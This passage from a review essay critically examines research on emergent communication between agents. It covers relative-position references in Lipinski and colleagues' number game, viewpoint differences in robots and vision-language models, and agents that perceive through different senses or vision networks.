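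Relative position and place in the picture may not be fully independent in Feng's separate pictures either. The pictures are 128 pixels wide and the shapes 28 to 40. When one shape is to the right of the other, the horizontal distance between them is 50 to 88 pixels. The program seems to keep both shapes entirely inside the picture, since two of the largest shapes just fit at the greatest distance (88 + 40 = 128).

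In that case, the centre of the left-hand shape is at least 14 pixels from the left edge, and the centre of the right-hand shape is at least

14 + 50 = 64 pixels

from it, which is the middle of the picture. The shape on the right is thus always in the right half. A speaker could say "circle in the right half, square in the left half" without comparing the two positions, and the listener would find the same thing in its own drawing. Separate pictures make exact places useless, but rough places still work.

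Success on the grid doesn't show that the agents communicate relative position, because the listener there learned from rewards and could have learned to respond to "circle in the right half" by putting the circle to the right of the square. A better test would use a larger picture with both shapes in the same half. Feng and colleagues did not test their agents on drawings made by other rules. They leave this for future work and suggest that different views of one scene could replace their drawing program.

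Akkerman and colleagues gave some agents relative positions directly, in a graph instead of a picture. The graph had one node for each shape and a label on the connection for their relative position. These agents were among the most successful, but their messages had almost no topographic similarity based on position. The messages may still have encoded relative position. The researchers measured distances between places in the grid, which the graph did not contain, so a code for relative position could have scored badly.

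*Speaking Your Language* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2024) takes a more direct approach. The speaker is not told which part of the whole scene it sees, and it has to identify a hidden item by its neighbours.

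## A speaker that sees only part of what the listener sees

In Lipinski and colleagues' game, the scene is a row of the numbers 0 to 59 in random order. The speaker sees five neighbouring places in the row, with −1 in place of the target. The listener sees the whole row and has to pick the target from five candidates, four of which are random distractors. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Messages have three symbols from an alphabet of 26, which gives 17,576 possible messages.

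The speaker in the number game can't see the target or the distractors, while speakers in many earlier games couldn't see the distractors but could see the target. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), by contrast, the speaker sees a whole map, and the listener, who has to walk to a flag, sees only one pixel in each direction. That speaker knows which path leads to the flag and only has to tell the listener. The speaker in the number game doesn't know the answer and has to help the listener work it out.

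### Finding a hidden number by its neighbours

Lipinski and colleagues illustrate the game with a shorter row:

7, 5, 2, 12, 10, 4, 3, 15, 16, 13, 14, 6, 9, 8, 11, 1

The target is 15, and the speaker sees 4, 3, −1, 16, 13, where −1 replaces the target. The speaker can say that the target comes right after 3. The listener then finds 3 in the row, reads the next number, and picks 15 from the candidates 7, 15, 11 and 9. "Two after 4", "one before 16" and "two before 13" would work equally well. The target is hidden, so the speaker can't name it. The speaker also can't call it the eighth number, because it doesn't know which part of the row it sees.

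A message like this combines its parts differently from "red circle". A red circle is both red and a circle, so the listener can check each candidate against each word separately. But the number 3 is not a property of the target, so the listener has to find it first and then apply "one after" to it.

When the target is at or near an end of the row, the speaker can identify it without mentioning a neighbour. The speaker's view is normally centred on the target, but it can't extend past the end of the row. If −1 comes first among the five places, the target must be the first number in the row. The speaker can recognise the second, second-to-last and last numbers the same way. In each case, the listener needs only the target's position, such as "first in the row".

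Because the distractors are random, the listener can usually identify the target without knowing the direction. In the example, 15 is the only candidate near 3, so "near 3" would have been enough. Suppose that in the full game the listener knows only that the target is within two places of a certain number. In 81 per cent of rounds, none of the four distractors is in the other three places, so the listener can identify the target. If it guesses in the remaining rounds, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent.

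The speaker could do even better by always naming the number just before the target, a code that depends on relative position but has no words for it. The listener would then always be right unless the target comes first in the row.

### Accuracy on new rows

The researchers trained 16 pairs of agents, each with a different random seed. They write that every pair was more than 98 per cent accurate, but the averages in their appendix are 93.0 per cent for rows of 60 numbers and 98.7 per cent for rows of 20. Even 93 per cent is slightly higher than the agents could have reached with "near 3" messages alone, so they must have used some information about direction, either in their messages or through a fixed convention.

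The agents could not have memorised the rows, because 60 numbers can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁸¹ ways. But away from the ends of a row, there are only 60 × 4 = 240 combinations of a neighbour and its place relative to the target. The agents trained on 200,000 examples, so they had almost certainly met every combination many times. The accuracy figures therefore don't show whether a speaker could combine a familiar number and a familiar place that it had never seen together.

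Agents trained on rows of 60 were still right 90.5 per cent of the time on rows of 40, but only 77 per cent on rows of 20. Lipinski and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because the shorter rows lack some of the numbers that speakers mention most often.

### Assigning meanings to symbols

To translate the messages, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information, a measure that linguists use to find words that tend to occur together. Here it compares how often part of a message, g, occurs together with some feature of the speaker's view, c, with how often this would happen by chance:

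NPMI(g, c) = log₂ [ P(g, c) ÷ ( P(g) · P(c) ) ] ÷ [ −log₂ P(g, c) ]

The score is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they never occur together.

Suppose 1 per cent of messages end in the symbols 0, 2, and the speaker sees the number 18 every time it sends one. Since the speaker sees four of the 60 numbers, 18 is visible in one round in 15. The score is log₂ 15 ÷ log₂ 100, or about 0.59. Even a perfectly reliable word for 18 scores below 1, because 18 is often visible when the speaker doesn't mention it.

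The paper's pseudocode makes the scores too high because it sets the chance that a given number is visible in a round at 1 in 60. The word for 18 would then score 0.89, and an equally common but unrelated pair of symbols would score 0.19 instead of 0. This probably makes little difference, since the researchers got their best translations of number words by ignoring scores below 0.5.

The method looks for three kinds of meaning:

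1. It compares whole messages with the four end positions, and with each number in each place relative to the target.
2. It compares single symbols and pairs of neighbouring symbols with the numbers the speaker can see. The best matches become number words.
3. It removes the number word from a message and checks where that number was in the speaker's view. If the leftover symbol regularly goes with one place, it becomes a place word.

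In one pair's language, 0, 2 at the end of a message stood for 18, and 7 at the beginning meant that the target was two places to the right of the number named. The message 7, 0, 2 therefore meant "two to the right of 18", and the speaker sent it when it saw 18 at the left edge of its view and the target in the middle. (The paper's sample dictionary reverses the direction of 7, but the text and the worked example agree on this reading.)

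The same dictionary has 8, 14 for the number 30, so the message 7, 8, 14 should mean "two to the right of 30". Each number needs two symbols because there are 60 numbers and only 26 symbols, which leaves one of the three symbols for the place.

### How many languages had place words

The table shows how often the method found each kind of message. The last column counts only the runs in which that kind appeared.

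| Kind of message | Share of runs | Average share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message for an end position | 99% | 1% |
| Whole message for a number in a particular place | 45% | 10% |
| Message with a number word | 100% | 34% |
| Message with a place word | 25% | 56% |

These figures are averages over many settings of the method, and some of the underlying values vary widely with the settings. For example, messages with number words make up between 0 and 99.7 per cent of the vocabulary.

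Three quarters of the pairs therefore played the game well without any place words the method could detect. They may have followed a fixed convention, such as always naming the number before the target, or they may have expressed place in a way the method misses. A code like Kharitonov and Baroni's, in which one symbol gave x − y and the other x + y, would be hard to find by matching symbols to meanings one at a time.

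### Testing the translations on the listener

A symbol can occur alongside a number in the data even if the listener doesn't interpret it as that number. To check for this, Lipinski and colleagues built messages from their dictionaries, created rows to match those messages, and tested whether the trained listeners chose the right candidate.

| Messages built from | Average accuracy | Best result |
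|---|---|---|
| Whole messages for end positions | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages for a number in a particular place | 36% | 37% |
| Number words, with 0 in place of the place word | 22% | 28% |
| Number words and place words | 30% | 78% |

The 78 per cent result is good evidence that at least one pair had a partly compositional language. The researchers put the parts together at random, and the listener usually understood the result. This is more direct evidence than topographic similarity, because it shows that the listener uses the parts. But the average was 30 per cent, so most other results were close to guessing.

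The result for number words alone is more puzzling than the researchers suggest. They expected accuracy near chance without the place words, and took the higher scores when those words were included as confirmation that they had identified them correctly. But a listener that understood "18" could have looked for a candidate near 18 and been right about 90 per cent of the time. Either many number words are mistranslated, or listeners understand them only alongside particular other symbols. The symbol 0 was also a poor choice for filling the gap, since it is part of several words in the sample dictionary and may have misled the listener.

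Lipinski and colleagues offer two explanations for the low scores. Some words may depend on context, as in English, where people pilot planes but not cars. Some messages may also combine their parts by a more complicated rule than putting one after the other. Either could be true, but the experiment can't distinguish them from mistakes in the dictionary. The agents communicate successfully in more than 90 per cent of rounds, but for most pairs the dictionary explains very little of how they do it.

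*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents a more general method inspired by this one. It finds the string of symbols and the meaning that are most strongly associated, removes both wherever they occur together, and repeats the search on what remains. This makes it less likely to match a symbol to a meaning that another symbol already accounts for. Boldt and Mortensen also tried the normalised measure but found that ordinary mutual information, which gives more weight to common pairs, worked better.

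The method found 1,124 separate items in the language agents used in Mu and Goodman's ordinary game and 351 in the language from the concept game, including one for "circle" and one for "not blue". But it represents the meaning of a message as an unordered set. A set containing "18", "30", "left" and "right" doesn't record which number is on which side, so the method would need changes before it could translate a language about relative position.

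### Why the ends of the row get their own signals

Almost every pair had a separate message for each end position. One pair used 11, 11, 11 for the first number in the row and 18, 18, 18 for the last. Lipinski and colleagues think that the agents use whole messages here because these cases make up only 1 to 2 per cent of the data and because there is nothing to break down into parts. They add that the agents could easily shorten such messages to a single symbol if they were under pressure to be brief.

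The second reason seems stronger than the first. "First in the row" identifies the target by itself, so the speaker has no number to combine it with. The end positions are rare as a group, but each is a single meaning that accounts for about 0.5 per cent of rounds, by the researchers' estimate. If speakers used all 240 combinations of number and place equally often in the other rounds, each combination would account for about 0.4 per cent. A message for "first in the row" would then be at least as common as one for "two to the right of 18". In De Ponte and colleagues' model of iterated learning, too, common meanings kept irregular signals longer than rare ones did.

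Some of these signals also have a little internal structure. The pair that used 11, 11, 11 for the first number used 0, 11, 11 for the second, and used the symbol 11 nowhere else. Symbols reserved for the ends of the row appeared in three of the 16 runs.

### Whether these were the first positional references

Lipinski and colleagues state that no earlier research had shown agents developing references to relative position. Lipinski (2025) repeats the claim in *Temporal Dynamics in Emergent Communication* but calls the references "spatio-temporal", because left and right in a row of numbers could equally be read as before and after.

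The claim is too broad. Feng and colleagues had published their game with two shapes in 2023, and *Speaking Your Language* does not mention their paper or results. In *Learning to cooperate*, Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020) had also found signals for directions such as "left" and "up". Their speakers saw a goal on a five-by-five grid and had to guide a listener to it.

In both earlier games, however, the agents could have referred to fixed places instead of relationships. The right-hand shape in Feng's pictures seems always to have been in the right half. Kajić's listener always started from the centre of the grid, so "left" could have meant the left part of the map. Except near the ends of the row, the speaker in the number game can't refer to fixed places, because it doesn't know where in the row its five places are.

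Lipinski and colleagues designed a game in which the speaker can usually communicate only relative position. They found evidence of separate symbols for it in a quarter of the runs, but the evidence from their test is strong in only some of those. The signals that the test confirmed most clearly, those for the ends of the row, describe fixed places rather than relative positions.

The experiment also has no version in which the speaker sees more. If the speaker could see the target, it could name it, and if it could see the whole row, it could count places. Under the rules of the game, hiding the target and part of the row removes both options, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the view has to be hidden before place words develop.

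### References to earlier rounds

In *It's About Time* (Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues, 2023), the same group had already studied whether agents can refer to the past. Each object in the game had eight attributes with eight possible values, and the target was sometimes the same as one of the last eight. The speaker could describe the object again or send something like "the same as four rounds ago".

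Standard agents process each round separately. The researchers instead fed the network 128 rounds as one sequence, so its memory carried over from one round to the next. They also built agents that combined both methods. For some agents of each kind, they also trained the listener to say how many rounds ago the object had last appeared.

A message counted as a reference to n rounds ago only if the speaker used it exclusively when the target had also appeared n rounds earlier. All of the sequential agents and 97 to 99 per cent of the combined ones developed such a message, but none of the standard agents did. The additional objective did not help, and the agents didn't need repeated targets in training. Lipinski and colleagues conclude that agents need the change in architecture, but no special pressure, to develop these messages.

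The first part is true almost by definition. A speaker with no memory of earlier rounds describes a repeated object exactly as it did the first time, so it cannot reserve any message for repeats. The change gave the agents the information they were supposed to talk about.

The second part is less certain, because a single qualifying message was enough for a run to count. If memory makes a speaker vary its wording from round to round for any reason, the speaker will use some messages only once or twice, and a few of these will be used for repeated targets by chance. This would explain why agents succeeded on the measure even when fewer than 1 per cent of their training targets were repeats. The references also did not improve accuracy. When the distractors differed from the target in only one attribute, repeated targets raised accuracy from about 72 to 85 per cent, but standard agents improved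 just as much.

The messages from one combined pair are better evidence. The researchers showed the speaker a series of objects, each ten times in a row. For twelve different objects, the speaker sent one message at the first appearance and then the message 25, 6, 9, 3, 2 at each of the other nine. Since this repeated message was the same for all twelve objects, it can't have described their attributes, and its natural translation is "same again".

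## Speakers and listeners that perceive the scene differently

In the number game, both agents read the row in the same direction, and in Feng's pictures both looked at the shapes from the same side, so "left" could mean the same thing to both. Two agents standing in different parts of a room can't rely on this. Agents can also differ in the sense they use, such as sight or hearing, or in the network that processes what they see. These differences might change what messages are about, how they are built, or only how often the agents succeed.

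### Robots that watch a ball from different places

In *Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language*, Steels and Loetzsch (2008) studied differences in viewpoint with Sony's robot dogs. Two robots wander around a room until each can see both a ball and the other robot. An experimenter then pushes the ball a short way, and the speaker describes the movement by a feature that sets it apart from earlier ones, such as the ball ending up on the right. The round succeeds if the listener knows all the words and finds that their meaning fits the latest movement but not the earlier ones.

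Each of these agents uses a list of words made of random syllables, not a neural network, and keeps a score for every link between a word and a meaning. Success raises the score of a link by 0.05 and failure lowers it by the same amount. A speaker that has no word for something invents one. A listener that hears an unknown word works out for itself what was distinctive about the movement and takes that as the meaning. In Steels and Loetzsch's example, five agents took turns using the two robot bodies.

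| Condition | Successful rounds |
|---|---|
| Both agents see through the same camera | About 90% |
| Each agent sees through its own robot's camera | Under 10% |
| Own cameras, and each agent can work out the other's view | About 90% |
| The same, and speakers also express whose view they are using | High, but slower to reach the same level |

The second condition fails because direction depends on the viewer. When two robots face each other, a ball that rolls to the speaker's left rolls to the listener's right. If they stand at right angles, the ball rolls towards or away from the listener. The listener learns a new word from its own view, but the robots keep moving, so it hears the same word with a different direction each time, and no link between the word and a direction can keep a high score.

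If the robots always faced each other, two agents could manage with mirrored meanings, so that a word meant "left" to one and "right" to the other. A third agent would break this arrangement, because its meaning for the word would have to be the opposite of both of theirs. The agents could also have avoided directions, but of the twelve features they recorded, only the length of the ball's path did not depend on where the viewer stood.

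In the third condition, each robot estimates the other's position and recalculates how the ball's movement looks from there. The speaker can then describe the ball from either view, and the listener checks the words against both. Steels and Loetzsch programmed this ability into the robots, so the experiment shows that the ability is enough to make spatial words learnable, but not that agents would discover it by themselves.

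In the last condition, the speaker also had to express whose view it had chosen. One group of agents used *tenafa* for "moves left", *pugiza* for "from my view" and *gugita* for "from yours", so *pugiza tenafa* meant "moves left from my view". The listener no longer had to try both views, which greatly reduced the number of recalculations.

This is the clearest case in which a difference in perception led to a new reusable part, but the structure came mostly from the programming. Steels and Loetzsch had already represented "from my view" as a separate unit of meaning, so a speaker with a word for "moves left" only had to invent a word for the rest of the meaning. Even so, another agent's list included a single word, *bikagi*, for "moves backward from your view", though with a low score.

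The agents could also succeed without fully agreeing on what a word meant. They succeeded in 16 of 21 consecutive logged rounds, but in three of those 16, one agent took a word to mean "moves right" and the other took it to mean "ends up on the right".

### People and models that already speak English

People face the same problem when they give directions across a room. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (Tang, Mao and Suhr, 2024) compared them with vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. The speaker and listener stand in different places in a 3D scan of a real room that contains three balls. The speaker sees the target in blue and the other two balls in red. The listener sees all three in red and has to pick the target from a single written description, so random guessing is right a third of the time.

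The researchers collected 2,970 descriptions from people, covering 1,485 scenes, and showed each description to three other people. They then replaced the speaker, the listener or both with models. Ferret and Groma are models designed to link phrases to regions of a picture, and ViperGPT writes short programs to analyse the picture. The table averages results across scenes with randomly placed balls and scenes in which a program had learned to place the balls to confuse GPT-4o.

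| Speaker | Person listens | GPT-4o listens | LLaVA-1.5 listens | Ferret listens | Groma listens | ViperGPT listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 88% | 67% | 63% | 69% | 65% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 59% | 59% | 65% | 66% | 54% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56% | 50% | 43% | 56% | 59% | 49% |

Replacing either person with GPT-4o lowered the score by more than 20 points, so the model had trouble both describing targets and understanding descriptions. People did no better than Ferret or Groma at interpreting GPT-4o's descriptions, which suggests that many of those descriptions didn't identify the target.

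People often located the target ball from one person's point of view, as in "on your left" or "closest to me", while the models mostly related it to furniture and other objects. People tended to describe the target by its place among the other balls when the two views were similar, and relied more on other objects and their own viewpoint when the views were very different.

Tang and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5, the weaker speaker, on the choices that people made after reading 200 of its descriptions. The best method also learned from failures. If the speaker wrote description x for target t and the listener chose ball c instead, the description presumably fitted c better, so the reward was

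p(x | c) − p(x | t)

where p is the probability that the speaker gives to the description for each ball. If the listener chose correctly, the reward was 1. This raised success with human listeners from 58.9 to 69.3 per cent, slightly above GPT-4o's 67.1 per cent on the same test but far below the 90.6 per cent for human speakers.

Training also raised the share of analysed descriptions that used the listener's viewpoint from 3 to 21 per cent, and the share that used the speaker's own from 9 to 21 per cent. The average length fell from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 16, about the same as for people, although this method used no human descriptions. The reward thus taught the model to do something like what Steels and Loetzsch's robots did with *pugiza* and *gugita*, but the model already had English words for it. The experiment shows an effect on content and success, but it can't show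 whether different views lead to compositional language.

### Newer models with partial views of a room

More recent models have done better at some parts of this task than others. In *Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model see different parts of a computer-generated room and talk for up to ten rounds. One then answers a multiple-choice question that requires both views. Pairs of people answered 95 per cent of a sample of the questions correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for guessing.

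Gemini 3 Pro was right 92 per cent of the time when asked which object both agents could see, but only 46 per cent when the answerer had to give the direction, from its own position, of an object that only its partner could see. GPT-5.2 scored 52 per cent on these direction questions, where chance is 25. These questions require the same recalculation that Steels and Loetzsch programmed into their robots, but the agents must also work out each other's position by talking. When the agents had to judge whether a map of the room was correct, even the best models did little better than guessing, while people were right 94 per cent of the time.

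Part of the difficulty comes from having to communicate. A single copy of Gemini 3 Flash that saw both views was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for two copies that talked. For the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. Sikarwar and colleagues also examined 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed conversations. They found that 46 per cent of the errors were about which objects in the two views were the same, and 20 per cent came from misperceiving an object. The rest involved spatial reasoning, such as swapping left and right when adopting the partner's view.

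People used about 200 words per conversation, while the models averaged 438. People also named fewer new objects as they went on, while Gemini 3 Pro kept listing more. When a conversation had gone wrong, people recovered 79 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 28 per cent. Companies have since released stronger models than Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, so these figures from early 2026 may well understate what the best models can now do.

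*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (Chaudhuri and Ghosh, 2026) found a much smaller loss in performance from communicating, using five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each speaker sees one of two to six views and writes a message of about 60 words, and the listener sees no pictures. The researchers removed questions that could be answered without any picture. On the remaining questions, in nine of ten comparisons, this arrangement scored less than four points below one model with all the views. In one of them it scored slightly higher.

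The single models with every view were right only 29 to 39 per cent of the time. They had little accuracy to lose, so these comparisons do not show that words lose little spatial information. The largest loss, ten points, came in the comparison with the most accurate single model. That loss also depended on which questions were used, since it shrank to two points when a model from a different family filtered them.

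Chaudhuri and Ghosh then rewarded speakers according to the probability the listener assigned to the right answer. In the comparison with the ten-point loss, accuracy rose from 28.7 to 34.7 per cent with messages that averaged 49 words, and to 35.2 per cent with a method whose messages ran to 108 words. The single model with all the views scored 38.7 per cent. Untrained speakers tended to describe their whole picture. In the example the researchers analyse, trained speakers began with the spatial relation in the question and named landmarks the others could probably see. As in Tang's experiment, learning from the listener's success changed what speakers mentioned.

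### Pictures for one agent, words or sounds for the other

All these agents see the same room, so a speaker can still refer to anything visible from both places. When speaker and listener use different senses, they have much less in common. In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2017), the speaker sees a photograph of a mammal and the listener has only short dictionary descriptions of 60 mammals. Both agents send messages made of binary symbols, with 32 symbols per message in the standard version. The listener decides when to stop and choose a mammal, up to a limit of ten exchanges.

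The listener picked the right description for 86 per cent of new photographs of mammals used in training. For ten mammals not used in training, it ranked the right description in its top seven of 70 up to 45 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Conversations were longer for animals that were hard for a separate image classifier to recognise.

In Evtimova and colleagues' game, the listener has only one description of each mammal, so details peculiar to one photograph don help it. The same was true in Ben Zion and colleagues' game, where the agents saw different members of a class. But Evtimova and colleagues didn't test a version in which both agents saw photographs, so their results don't show how much the difference in what the agents saw changed the messages.

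These results also don't show an effect on structure. Longer messages improved accuracy on unfamiliar mammals but not on familiar ones, and the researchers suggest that a larger channel lets agents break down what they see into more general descriptions. The accuracy gain can't confirm this, because entangled codes can generalise too. The researchers also acknowledge that using a fixed set of binary symbols for messages effectively rules out syntax.

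*Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* makes the missing comparison using nearly the same game. The speaker hears a sound and the listener sees pictures from six classes. In the control, both agents hear sounds.

| Binary symbols per message | Sound to picture | Sound to sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 36% |
| 5 | 70% | 87% |
| 10 | 81% | 82% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 85% | 87% |

The study concludes that agents with different senses need longer messages. Almost all the evidence for this is in the second row. Gaps of a few points mean little, because each figure is the best accuracy reached, and accuracy with sounds alone goes from 87 to 82 and back to 87 per cent as messages get longer. More consistently, listeners with pictures were less certain of their choices at every message length.

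When the listener saw pictures, the speakers' messages still reflected the pitch of the sound, although less clearly than in the control. Pitch was useless to that listener because it varied at random within each class in the artificial data. This fits the earlier conclusion that useless details do no harm when messages are plentiful.

To look for structure, the researchers flipped individual symbols in ten-symbol messages. For hearts, changing the last symbol from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to chance. But that symbol was also 0 for the other shapes, so it can't have meant "heart" by itself. They conclude that a symbol's meaning depends on the symbols around it, whether the agents use different senses or the same one. At least with different senses, the agents had little reason to give symbols independent meanings, because the speaker only had to convey the class.

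The researchers also took a speaker trained with a picture-viewing listener and paired it with a listener trained in the sound-only game. Accuracy was 9 per cent at first but reached 53 per cent after two more passes through the training data and 75 per cent after fifteen, while accuracy with the original partner fell from 83 to 78 per cent. The initial failure may reflect separate training rather than the difference in senses, since any two pairs that train separately are likely to settle on different conventions. The study doesn't report the same test with two sound-only pairs.

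### Different vision networks

Agents that look at the same photograph can perceive it differently if their vision networks differ. Mahaut and colleagues used seven pretrained networks that varied in design, training data or training method. They kept these networks fixed and trained only small added layers for communicating. The listener chose among 64 photographs, so random guessing would be right 1.6 per cent of the time. The messages were lists of 16 or 64 continuous numbers, which can carry far more detail than a few symbols. The usual tests for reusable symbols don't apply to such messages.

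The table shows the results for messages of 64 numbers. The agents had trained only on ImageNet photographs.

| Test photographs | Same vision network | Different vision networks |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs from ImageNet | 99% | 99% |
| Unfamiliar kinds of object | 95% | 82% |
| All from one ImageNet category | 47% | 49% |
| Places | 100% | 95% |
| Celebrity faces | 98% | 48% |
| Small, blurry pictures of objects | 81% | 26% |

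With familiar material, pairs with different vision networks were as successful as pairs with the same network. With unfamiliar material, they usually did worse, and the gap was largest for faces and blurry pictures. Agents with the same network may have been able to use fine details that two different networks represent differently. Mahaut and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the faces. If this explanation is right, different networks do push agents away from such details, but the agents then do worse when they need those details to tell the candidates apart.

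The noise test doesn't support this idea. Pairs with the same network fell to chance on it, as did pairs with different networks, so the difference in vision can't explain the result. A more likely cause is that all these agents used the final output of fixed networks, most of which had learned to classify objects, and these outputs may hardly differ between noise pictures. This is only a guess, and the agents of Kouwenhoven and colleagues did beat chance on noise with a pretrained network.

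Mahaut and colleagues also analysed the messages of one pair with different networks and found directions in the message space that corresponded to recognisable features, such as black dogs on white backgrounds. This suggests that the messages conveyed more than raw pixel values, but without the same analysis of a pair with identical networks, the finding doesn't show that the difference in vision was responsible.

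### New words from vision-language models

Vision-language models differ from one another in both vision and language. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, January 2026) tested four of them, including GPT-4o, in a game with ten pictures. The speaker and listener saw the same pictures in a different order. The researchers asked the speaker to invent a concise language for the pictures and then describe the target in it. They didn't train the models.

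When GPT-4o played both speaker and listener, and the listener knew about the new language, short invented descriptions worked better than equally short English ones for flags and everyday photographs, but not for computer-generated scenes with several objects. With about ten characters per flag, accuracy was 89 per cent in the invented language and 79 per cent in English. When limited to one word, GPT-4o also made up words without being asked, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph.

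In a further test with deliberately obscure codes, two copies of one model understood each other better than two different models did when neither pair had a shared dictionary. This difference in communication success could come from similar naming habits as easily as from similar vision.

Most of the concise languages were close to holistic codes. The dictionaries averaged between 9 and 13 entries for ten pictures, or about one word per picture. Some words, like "Surfdog", joined two English words, but that structure came from English and not from different views, since both agents saw the same pictures. In the scenes with several objects, GPT-4o sometimes defined one new word using others. It used *zorp* for a matte cylinder, *plok* for a small cube, and *snarp* for a zorp and a plok close together. The definition of *snarp* includes a spatial relation, but no part of the word means "close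 to", so a speaker couldn't reuse part of *snarp* to describe two cubes side by side.
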